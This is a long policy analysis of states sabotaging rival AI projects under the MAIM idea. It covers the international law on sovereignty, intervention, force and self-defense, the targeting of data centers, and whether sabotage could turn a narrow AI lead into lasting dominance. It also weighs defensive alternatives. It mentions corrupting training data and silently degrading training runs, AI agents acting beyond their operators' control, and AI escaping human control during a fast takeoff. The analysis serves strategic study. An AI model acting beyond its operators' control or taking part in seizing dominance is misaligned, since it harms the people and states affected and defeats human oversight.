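The rule against intervention is less controversial. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. It held that a state may not coerce another state on matters that the other has the right to decide freely, such as its economic system. B's policy on AI is probably such a matter, particularly if AI is a national priority, as in China.

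It is harder to show that the sabotage was coercive. On a narrow view, coercion means making a state do something or stop doing it. If B's leaders blame the failure on their own engineers, A has not made them change any decision. Braverman favored a broader view, in which depriving a state of control over matters it has the right to decide can be enough. Her examples were attacks on hospitals, energy supplies, financial systems and elections. The closest American example is interference with vaccine research, but the United States tied that to a government's ability to protect public health. Sabotaging a company's unfinished chatbot is a much weaker case than any of these.

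*Attacking Big Data*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, directly addresses sabotage of Chinese AI. In it, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen focus on corrupting training data and argue that the intended result matters more than the corruption itself. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could impede Chinese AI without breaking international law, though they say they are not recommending one. But in their summary they consider only the rules on force and intervention. A lawyer who accepted the French or Chinese view of sovereignty would reach a different conclusion.

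The purpose of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) weakens its legal position, because unlawful intervention requires coercion. A state that secretly sabotages a rival's project to gain two months may not be coercing the rival, but one that attacks to make the rival abandon superintelligence plainly is. Open warnings would make deterrence more predictable, but they would also make the coercion easier to prove.

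Export controls are much easier to defend under international law than sabotage. The International Court of Justice refused to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a prohibited intervention. The United States could therefore set Chinese developers back many months by refusing to sell them chips and still have a better legal defense than if it set them back two months by hacking.

### When sabotage becomes force

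Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), Schmitt and Pakkam reviewed governments' statements and found that every state that had addressed when a cyber operation counts as force judged it by its consequences. They also found wide agreement that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects counts as force. Schmitt led the project that produced the Tallinn Manual, so he has a stake in showing that states follow it, but the review quotes the governments themselves.

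The manual likewise treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of non-cyber operations that count as force. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the Nicaragua judgment, where the Court used it to identify armed attacks (International Law Blog, 2026).

A's small errors would probably not count as force, since the chips still work and nobody is hurt. France is more willing than most states to treat an operation without physical effects as force, depending on the target, the attacker and the depth of the intrusion. One of its examples is penetrating military systems to weaken French defenses. France might therefore treat the same errors as force if its armed forces were running the project.

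Physical damage affects whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, an act of force but disagreed over whether it was an armed attack. Corn and Jensen note that no state has publicly called Stuxnet a use of force. An operation that ruined the transformers at an AI data center would probably cause the same disagreement.

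The distinction between a use of force and an armed attack matters because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense only against an armed attack. France follows the International Court of Justice in reserving that term for the gravest uses of force. Its examples include a failure of critical infrastructure that paralyzes much of the country or kills many people. The United States applies essentially the same test to both, so an American president could claim a right of self-defense at a lower level of damage. Sabotage of a single training run would probably not qualify as an armed attack under either country's position.

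Repeated sabotage of foreign data centers might count as an armed attack even if no single operation does. France says that separate cyberattacks can add up to an armed attack if their combined effects are grave enough. By that standard, a campaign meant to freeze a rival's AI progress could qualify.

The table shows how the answers change with the facts. They are judgments, since no international court has ruled on a comparable operation.

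| Facts | Sovereignty | Intervention | Force | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors in a private run | Violated for France and China, not for the UK; unclear for the US | Possible if coercion has a broad meaning | Very unlikely | No |
| Spying only | Probably violated for China, not for the UK; doubtful for the US | No | No | No |
| Temporary outage | Same dispute as for small errors | Likelier if hospitals or banks lose service | Unlikely unless people are hurt | Very unlikely |
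| Ruined power equipment | Violated for most states | Likely if A wants to stop the project | Probable | Disputed |
| Small errors at a site in country C | C's sovereignty is at issue, not mainly B's | Possible | Very unlikely | No |
| Small errors in a run by B's armed forces | Same dispute as for small errors | Somewhat likelier | Possible for France | Very unlikely |

The third-country case matters for American companies with sites in the Gulf. If state A sabotages an American company's data center in the Emirates, the Emirates has the clearest claim, even though the company bears most of the loss. A could not avoid that claim by arguing that its quarrel was with the United States.

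A might also cause more damage than it intended, for example if its AI agents attacked a supplier that also served a hospital. Good intentions would be a weak defense, since an operation's legal category depends mainly on its effects. The American position does list intent as one factor, and under Australia's, the relevant consequences are those the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected. An agency that released agents it couldn't control could hardly claim that the damage was unforeseeable.

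### Self-defense before an attack

If the operation would otherwise be illegal, A needs a justification. The CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists three justifications for using force: the consent of the state where it is used, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense. B won't consent, and if B is China or the United States, it can veto a Security Council resolution. A would therefore have to claim self-defense.

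States that accept self-defense before an attack begins usually require the attack to be imminent. France allows it in exceptional cases, if a sufficiently serious attack is imminent and certain, but rejects preventive self-defense. Australia is more flexible. Its attorney general said in a 2017 speech, which Australia included in its submission to the United Nations, that a state may act when it would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively.

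Supporters of MAIM could invoke the Australian test by arguing that nobody will be able to stop superintelligence once it exists. But the test also requires that the other state be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, and B's decision to train a powerful model doesn't show such a commitment. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could count as an imminent armed attack. A fully automated research program might bring B closer to a dangerous capability, but A would still have to show what B meant to do with it.

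Past cases offer little legal support for preventive attacks. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program, but that precedent is no safer. The United States and Israel claimed self-defense for their 2026 war on Iran, but legal experts writing for Just Security believe it violated Article 2(4).

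### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. It must be proportionate and may not involve force. It must also respond to an earlier violation, which is the main problem for A, because no rule prohibits B from training a powerful model. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases Chinese AI research is not a prohibited intervention against the United States, which removes one possible basis for countermeasures.

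The victim of sabotage has a better case. If A illegally set B's training back two months, B could disrupt A's next run for a similar time to make A stop. Shutting off a town's water would be much harder to defend. B should also choose reversible measures where possible, such as blocking access to a system rather than destroying chips. France doesn't always require the victim to give notice first, because a warning might let the attacker hide. France does not accept countermeasures on behalf of another state, so in its view the United States could not take them for the Emirates. Britain has suggested that states consider whether the law allows them to respond together.

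A state can plead necessity even without an earlier violation by the other state. Breaking a rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The plea fits fear of losing control of AI better than fear of a rival's dominance, since a runaway system could endanger B as well as A.

But A would have to prove the danger and rule out other solutions, including negotiation. In 1997 the Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because the environmental dangers were uncertain. It accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, which is far more than anyone can currently show about superintelligence. A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. That would be a serious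 problem for A, which would be building similar systems itself. Necessity can never excuse a use of force.

### "Act of war" and the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. This is a weak claim about current law. The UN Charter's rules depend on force and armed attack, not on the older expression "act of war". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. If building up an army is not an attack, it is difficult to see why developing a dual-use technology would be one.

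The claim is more plausible as a prediction that norms will shift, since customary law changes when enough states act differently and say that the law permits it. But covert sabotage can't easily create a new custom, because a government that denies an operation isn't claiming a legal right to carry it out. Governments could also write thresholds into a treaty, which would make crossing one a violation.

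Publicly threatening sabotage could itself be illegal. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A threat to introduce small errors into a training run would probably not violate Article 2(4), because the errors would not be force, but the threat could still be evidence of coercion. A threat to bomb a data center unless B stops training would violate Article 2(4) unless A had a right of self-defense. This affects every step of MAIM's escalation ladder, because the milder steps are supposed to persuade B that missiles may follow.

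A government could try to avoid the problem by keeping its threats vague, as nuclear powers do, and the Court did not condemn the general policy of deterrence. But nuclear powers normally threaten to respond to an attack, so the comparison does little to show that MAIM is lawful.

### The norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behavior in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus. One asks states not to conduct cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The norm therefore adds little if the activity is otherwise legal. The CCDCOE refers only to a "possible obligation" not to target critical infrastructure.

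Each country decides which infrastructure it considers critical, and Britain added data centers to its list in 2024. A commercial site that trains models but also supports banks or hospitals clearly provides a public service, while a site that only trains models may not do so during training. The norm would most obviously cover the power grid or water supply that serves an AI site.

### Data centers as targets in war

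Once an armed conflict has begun, different rules decide which targets are lawful, and they bind both sides regardless of who started it. An attacker may strike a civilian object only if it has become a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

Under this test, a data center that is running or training AI for military operations would usually qualify as a lawful target, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. One that trained a military model before the war would not qualify for that reason alone. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* adds that an attacker needs reliable evidence of intended military use, not just the possibility of it. A company training a general-purpose model is therefore not a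 lawful target merely because an army might use the model.

Iran said that it struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf because they supported its enemies. Iranian state television said the attack was meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military, but an attacker must establish that role before striking. According to Just Security, there was no public evidence of whether any military used the sites, and American storage rules make it unlikely that they held the most sensitive US data. If the sites had no current or planned military use, the strikes were illegal. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and calls the strikes likely war crimes, but the conditional conclusion fits the public evidence better.

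The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukraine's strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Both countries belong to a treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation can't justify the strikes by itself. They would be lawful only if the targeted buildings had a sufficient military role and the expected civilian harm wasn't excessive.

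Governments differ on how to treat a building with both civilian and military uses. The United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective, so they don't count damage to civilian servers inside against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks this damage does count, and that an attacker may have to use a cyber operation against the military servers if that is feasible and would spare the civilian ones. Even with a cyber operation, the attacker could justify only limited civilian harm if it expected little military gain, for example because the developer could restart a military training run from yesterday's checkpoint.

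The United States also accepts attacks on objects that help finance an enemy's war effort, such as oil for export. Most states reject this. Under the American interpretation, an AI company could be a lawful target if its profits or taxes supported the war, even if it did no military work, and the United States has many such companies.

These rules cover sabotage as well as bombing, but states disagree about which cyber operations count as an "attack" in the legal sense. France includes operations that disable equipment the victim must then repair or reinstall, even without physical damage. Australia's test is whether injury, damage or destruction is foreseeable. A malware infection that stopped an AI site for a week might therefore trigger the full targeting rules under France's interpretation, but only the general protections for civilians under Australia's.

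### Why a victim may never bring a case

A state can't complain about sabotage that it mistakes for a bug. If it discovers the intrusion, it still has to connect the operation to the leading state's government. That government would be responsible for a contractor acting on its instructions, but the targeted state might withhold its evidence of those instructions to protect a spy.

International law doesn't require the victim of a cyber operation to publish its evidence of who was responsible. The United States and France hold that the victim can decide this for itself, and the United States adds that the victim must act reasonably but need not be certain. This lets a government act on good evidence without revealing it, but also on bad evidence that nobody else can check. A countermeasure against an innocent state would still be illegal.

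Courts offer little help in a dispute between the main AI powers. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some way. The United States withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua dispute, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. China doesn't accept the Court's general jurisdiction either. Britain does, but it is not the most likely party to such a dispute.

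States also have reasons not to make legal accusations. A government that called small disruptions illegal would limit its own intelligence agencies, and one that declared an armed attack might face pressure to respond with force. France said in 2019 that no state had yet classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. China has urged "prudence" in applying the law of force to cyberspace, and researchers at the Hoover Institution and EU Cyber Direct have noted its reluctance to explain how the rules would work. Chinese state media are less cautious. An opinion article in Beijing Review (2025) accused American agencies of sabotage in Chinese networks and discussed when such operations become a use of force. It cited the Tallinn manuals, although it noted that mostly Western experts had written them.

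Because Iran did not publicly call Stuxnet a use of force, lawyers can't show how states understood the rules when an actual attack tested them, which makes future operations harder to judge. Iran's silence doesn't prove that it thought the attack was legal, since a government may stay quiet out of embarrassment or to protect its intelligence. A country considering sabotage of an AI project could consult plenty of official statements, but no case in which a victim and its attacker had argued over the same facts.

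## From a narrow lead to lasting dominance by way of sabotage

A government might accept the legal risk, and the risk of retaliation, if it thought sabotage could settle the AI competition for good. Its lead of perhaps six months would have to become permanent, by a route with five steps:

1. The leader's best AI systems are a few months ahead of its rivals'.
2. The leader sabotages the rivals' projects, and the gap widens.
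3. The leader's AI systems take over more of its AI research, so its progress speeds up and the gap widens further.
4. The leader uses its better AI to build a much stronger economy or military.
5. It becomes strong enough to dominate every other country and keep any of them from catching up.

The best-known accounts of AI dominance contain most of these steps, but they give sabotage a different role.

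### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). In his account, whether the leading project gets one depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once. Bostrom considers whether the leader would suppress its competitors after it has won, but not as a way of winning.

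Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, proposed the idea of a "pivotal act", a drastic action taken with the help of a powerful AI system to stop anyone else from building an AI that would kill everyone. His best-known example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced chips, though he offered it as a stand-in and not as his actual plan. This would be sabotage on a global scale, but it also requires the decisive breakthrough first. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that developers who planned such an act would frighten everyone else and make the race more dangerous.

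Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure, but their nuclear forces would still deter it from going further. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would escape nuclear deterrence as well, perhaps because it could find every hidden submarine or shoot down every missile. They think an intelligence recursion could lead to a strategic monopoly. In their example, developers run 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In their account, sabotage is mainly how other countries would stop a bid for dominance.

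AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, follows the five steps more closely. A fictional American company concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research, while its competitors are three to nine months behind. The Chinese government steals one of its models for China's leading AI company, and the American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on that company. The attacks do little immediate damage because the Chinese company has moved much of its computing into a heavily protected zone. The forecasters expect the leading country to gain a decisive advantage by default, and they expect the race to end in war, a deal or effective surrender. The advantage comes from automated research, and the sabotage adds almost nothing to it.

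Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND criticism of MAIM, writes in the Perry World House collection that a state which had developed AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage. He doesn't work out how much the state would gain.

### What a four-month delay is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and that the leader is six months ahead. Its models can then do tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as its rival's can. When the leader's models manage 40-hour tasks, the rival's manage about 14-hour tasks. If sabotage delays the rival by four months, the lead grows to ten months and the ratio to 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. The rival's models then manage only about seven-hour tasks when the leader's manage 40-hour ones.

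If progress continues at a steady pace, the ratio stays at 5.7. Two years later the leader would still be ten months ahead, although both countries would have far better AI. The gap keeps widening by itself only if progress accelerates. The lower rows of the table assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before for both countries, and that the leader's next doubling takes four months.

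| Pace of progress | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a ten-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, now or in two years | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Accelerating, now | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Accelerating, in two years | 8.1 | 24 |

The accelerating case begins with smaller ratios because progress was slower in the past. It can't continue indefinitely, since the formula gives infinite capability after 40 months. But if progress accelerates, a four-month delay now makes a much larger difference in two years, which is why a saboteur might care so much about timing.

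A ratio of 24 compares the length of tasks that the two countries' models can finish. It doesn't measure power, because it leaves out how many copies each country can run and whether the work is useful to an army. Both countries' models also keep improving. The rival reaches 40-hour tasks ten months after the leader does, so the leader has ten months to do something with its models that the rival cannot undo later.

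### Whether AI research has begun to compound

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much effective research effort grows when AI gets better, and how much AI gets better when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one.

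They put the first quantity at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. For the third, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. Together, these estimates imply that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The real gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback can't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding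 agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole development process. Replacing the tripling with that figure, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But if the engineers' true gain was twofold, the return is only a little over 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. AI research probably doesn't compound by itself yet, but it might soon.

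A lead might also compound only in narrow areas. AI could speed up the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, while improving much more slowly in messier fields. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues expect that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power if progress accelerated.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold from a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When it is above one, each improvement in AI research leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle. Two of his results matter to a saboteur. Compounding can end, because research gets harder as the easier ideas run out. Its speed is also limited by the time a developer needs to turn an improvement into a new model. If the number were 1.5 and that cycle took four months, a small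 gain would need about seven months to double, however much computing power the developer had.

Burtsev also finds that developers who learn from each other can set off an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose each of two developers gets a feedback of 0.7 from its own work and another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could reach the 1 needed to sustain acceleration alone, but by learning from each other, each reaches 1.1. If the first wrecked the second's project, the first would fall back to 0.7 and its acceleration would die out. The United States has several strong developers that learn from each other, so it could probably do without Chinese research. A leader with only one strong developer would have more to lose from sabotaging a rival.

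### Holding back every rival

The leader would have to sabotage every strong competitor, and China has several. The labor this takes may become cheaper. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that it will, much as Sulmeyer does, though states would still want to avoid undue escalation. Cheaper labor would help the leader prepare many operations at once, but it would help less against the rival's improving defenses and would not reduce the rival's anger.

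The leader must also prevent its own work from leaking. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) worry that many AI companies still have security closer to that of a university or startup. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, China's leading company is more than six months behind, and the Chinese government has its hackers steal an American company's newest model. Such a theft could erase most of a ten-month lead overnight.

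Stealing the leader's model wouldn't cancel its lead in chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both the quality of its AI and the number of chips it has to run it on. A thief with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies of the same model and would do less research. This is one of the better arguments that sabotage could turn a narrow lead into lasting dominance, because the American advantage in chips is larger and harder to steal than the advantage in models. But a leader that relied on its chips would have large data centers, which its rival could sabotage in turn. If the leader delayed its rival by four months and retaliation then delayed the leader by three, it would gain only one month.

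### From better AI to power

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. The last two could easily hurt the country that built AGI first, because a leader that lost control of its systems would gain no advantage from them, and rapid change might divide its society.

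James Fearon, a political scientist, gives a reason to expect a long wait before AGI yields a military advantage, even if everything goes well. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he supposes that AGI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions they disagree about, and teach an army to use the drones. He suspects that the most important military benefit of AGI will go to whichever country uses it to make its defense industry far more efficient.

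Mueller expects major economies and militaries to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If the leader needed three years, a ten-month lead would be far too short. To stretch a six-month lead to three years, the leader would have to delay its rival by 30 months, seven and a half times the delay in the example. The leader's models could then do tasks 512 times as long as the rival's could, but only if the rival never found a way to recover faster.

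*Against racing to AGI* argues that dominating a rival may take a much larger lead than people who want to race imagine. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, a country might need to be at level 30 when its rival is at level 15, rather than just one level ahead. A gap that large would be hard to open, because followers can copy, which usually makes catching up easier than advancing the frontier. An intelligence explosion might open it, but would also make it more likely that no human remained in control of the leading systems.

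### Why nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

A decisive strategic advantage would have to hold against countries with nuclear weapons, including Russia. Russia's arsenal doesn't depend on a frontier AI program, so sabotaging AI projects wouldn't weaken it. Fearon argues that nuclear powers would still be vulnerable to one another even with AGI, in which he includes superintelligence. To escape this vulnerability, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

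A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If the enemy had 200 weapons in separate places, and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be 13%. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict random moves chosen in secret.

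A perfect defense would also have to stop bombs that don't arrive by missile. Smugglers could bring small nuclear devices into the country long before a crisis, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Cyberattacks on the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and their owners can isolate those systems more thoroughly, as Delaney also notes.

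Fearon compares a great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a much stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the far greater power of the United States hasn't made an invasion safe or persuaded Kim Jong Un to give up his nuclear weapons.

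His argument is weaker against smaller gains. He accepts that AGI might help its first owner take marginal territory, and that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A country that could remove every intruder from its networks while disabling its enemy's communications might also fight much better for a time. Something like subnuclear dominance over weaker countries is therefore easier to imagine than a strategic monopoly.

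Believers in a monopoly can answer that nobody knows what a superintelligence might invent. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for weapons that nobody can foresee today. Fearon replies that if any capability is possible, no policy can guard against it, and racing to develop it first makes little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that such weapons are impossible, and it may not reassure a frightened government. Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a country might attack to prevent or secure dominance that was never achievable.

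### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, opposes the view that a country's priorities should be to avoid slowing its own AI development and to try to slow its competitors'. Sabotage by the leader takes the second priority to an extreme.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to assume, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the chances of war, of AI escaping human control and of someone misusing AI that works as intended. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because domination is less likely than supporters think.

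| Choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but in this table racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They think this is likely, since governments outside the race would see the racer's behavior as proof that they had to join. Sabotage would be stronger proof than any investment plan. They also suggest that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would lower the payoff for racing further and could make holding back the better choice even against a rival that raced.

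Speed also leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A leader could use the same argument to justify sabotage, because it could spend four extra months making its systems safe. This is probably the most defensible reason for sabotage. It holds only if the leader does slow down, and Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough for it to do so.

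### What would have to be true

For the whole route to work, several things would have to be true together:

- The leader's AI research compounds, and for long enough to matter.
- Sabotage keeps working against every strong rival, including those that have learned from earlier attacks.
- Rivals can't close the gap by stealing or copying the leader's work.
- Retaliation costs the leader less time than the sabotage gains.
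- The leader keeps control of its own AI while it improves very quickly.
- It turns better AI into factories and weapons before its rivals recover.
- Its new weapons overcome the nuclear forces of every other country, or those countries give in without using them.

The evidence is weakest for the last condition. Some of the other conditions conflict. Faster compounding, for example, makes a small lead more valuable, but it also makes the AI harder to control and gives rivals a stronger reason to attack.

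The speed of the takeoff limits the usefulness of sabotage in another way. Suppose, following Bostrom, that the leader wins if it completes the takeoff before its nearest rival begins. A leader with a six-month head start wins without sabotage if the takeoff lasts less than six months. If sabotage extends the lead by four months, the leader still fails to win if the takeoff lasts more than ten. Sabotage decides the outcome only if the takeoff lasts between six and ten months, and the leader would have to order it without knowing how long the takeoff would be.

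## Defense, reassurance and agreements as alternatives to sabotage

Even a government that doubts sabotage would win it the AI race has to worry about being sabotaged. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection groups the possible precautions by whether they would make an attack fail, make its consequences too severe for the attacker, or make it unnecessary. Mueller writes mostly about the United States deterring China, but China has the same options.

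China may need less deterrence than Americans assume. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and put them to use faster. It might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. A government that thought this way would gain little by attacking American developers.

### Making an attack fail

Mueller calls this approach "protect and preempt". A state can intercept attacks, hide its important sites, harden them, or spread the work across many sites, including allies' sites, so that losing one matters less. Hardening requires very different measures, because data centers need protection from missiles, software from hackers, and engineers from bribery or assassination.

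The state has to pay for these defenses in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and they also slow its AI progress. An attacker can also look for remaining weak points. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters attackers only if trying is expensive. Suppose a cyber operation costs $20 million and the attacker values success at $10 billion. Leaving retaliation aside, the operation is worth trying at any chance of success above 0.2%, so blocking 99% of attempts would not deter the attacker.

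Resilience helps more against cheap attacks because it reduces what a successful one achieves. Suppose spare equipment, frequent checks and a standby site slow a developer by 3%, or 11 days a year. In the earlier example of a silently degraded training run, noticing the errors within a week cut the delay from 65 days to 30. If the precautions do as well, they save more time than they take when the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 31%. The threshold is lower in practice because the same precautions also shorten ordinary failures. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could eventually overtake the country that won the initial sprint.

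As MAIM's supporters warn, hardening can backfire by looking like preparation for a bid for dominance. Spare transformers look much less threatening than a bunker, but if country A's security depends on being able to stop country B's project, anything that makes that project harder to stop threatens A, including good backups.

A state preempts by damaging its rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. This is also sabotage, and Mueller warns that it could set off a major war between the United States and China.

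### Making an attack costly

"Threaten and respond" looks cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces able to fight China. But it is hard to find a punishment that is both painful and believable. Retaliating in kind may not hurt enough. Suppose China is six months behind, delays American developers by four months, and loses four months to American retaliation. It would still be six months behind, but the breakthrough it feared would be four months further off. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess.

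A punishment that went beyond AI would hurt more, but the attacker might doubt that a president would order it over a ruined training run. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack on data centers, but they don't deter attacks below some level of damage, and nobody knows what that level is. A government can make its threat more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger it, though this also tells the rival what it can do without being punished. It can also put likely targets near cities, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate, but MAIM's supporters recommend keeping them away from cities to save lives.

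Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Mueller is somewhat reassured by the idea that attacks small enough to hide may do limited harm. This is less reassuring for AI than for most targets, because the silent errors in the earlier example delayed the developer far longer than the open attack did.

This approach backfires most easily during preparation. To retaliate by hacking, an agency needs hidden access to the rival's systems, and a rival that finds this access could mistake it for the start of sabotage.

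### Making an attack unnecessary

States sometimes start wars they expect to go badly because the alternative looks worse. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 and thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel the same way. Under "reassure and reward", a government tries to make peace more attractive. It could open some projects to inspection, let American and Chinese companies develop AI together, or leave its own data centers vulnerable, as in the MAIM proposal. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily leave its data centers vulnerable, since many private companies own them.

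Technology shared to calm a rival also strengthens it, and a rival that expects bad faith will notice whatever confirms its suspicion. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. Chip sales could work this way, because if China depended on American chips, it would lose them by attacking. But Washington has been giving up that leverage. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

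### Two strategies built on resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the fear that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage makes an all-out race dangerous for the United States. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives adversaries, without trying to win the race or slow it. It aims to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

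Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that steadied the Cold War. The obvious parallel is missile submarines, which let a president wait before responding to a doubtful warning of attack. A country can take most such steps alone, which is a large advantage when talks are slow. But a rival might see American work on counters to its weapons as another part of an arms race.

Mazarr calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would exchange promises with China not to attack AI projects, gather better intelligence on foreign AI development, and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which for Mazarr extends beyond AI companies to infrastructure, disaster recovery and training people to work when systems fail. He would also hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, which fits poorly with the openness he recommends.

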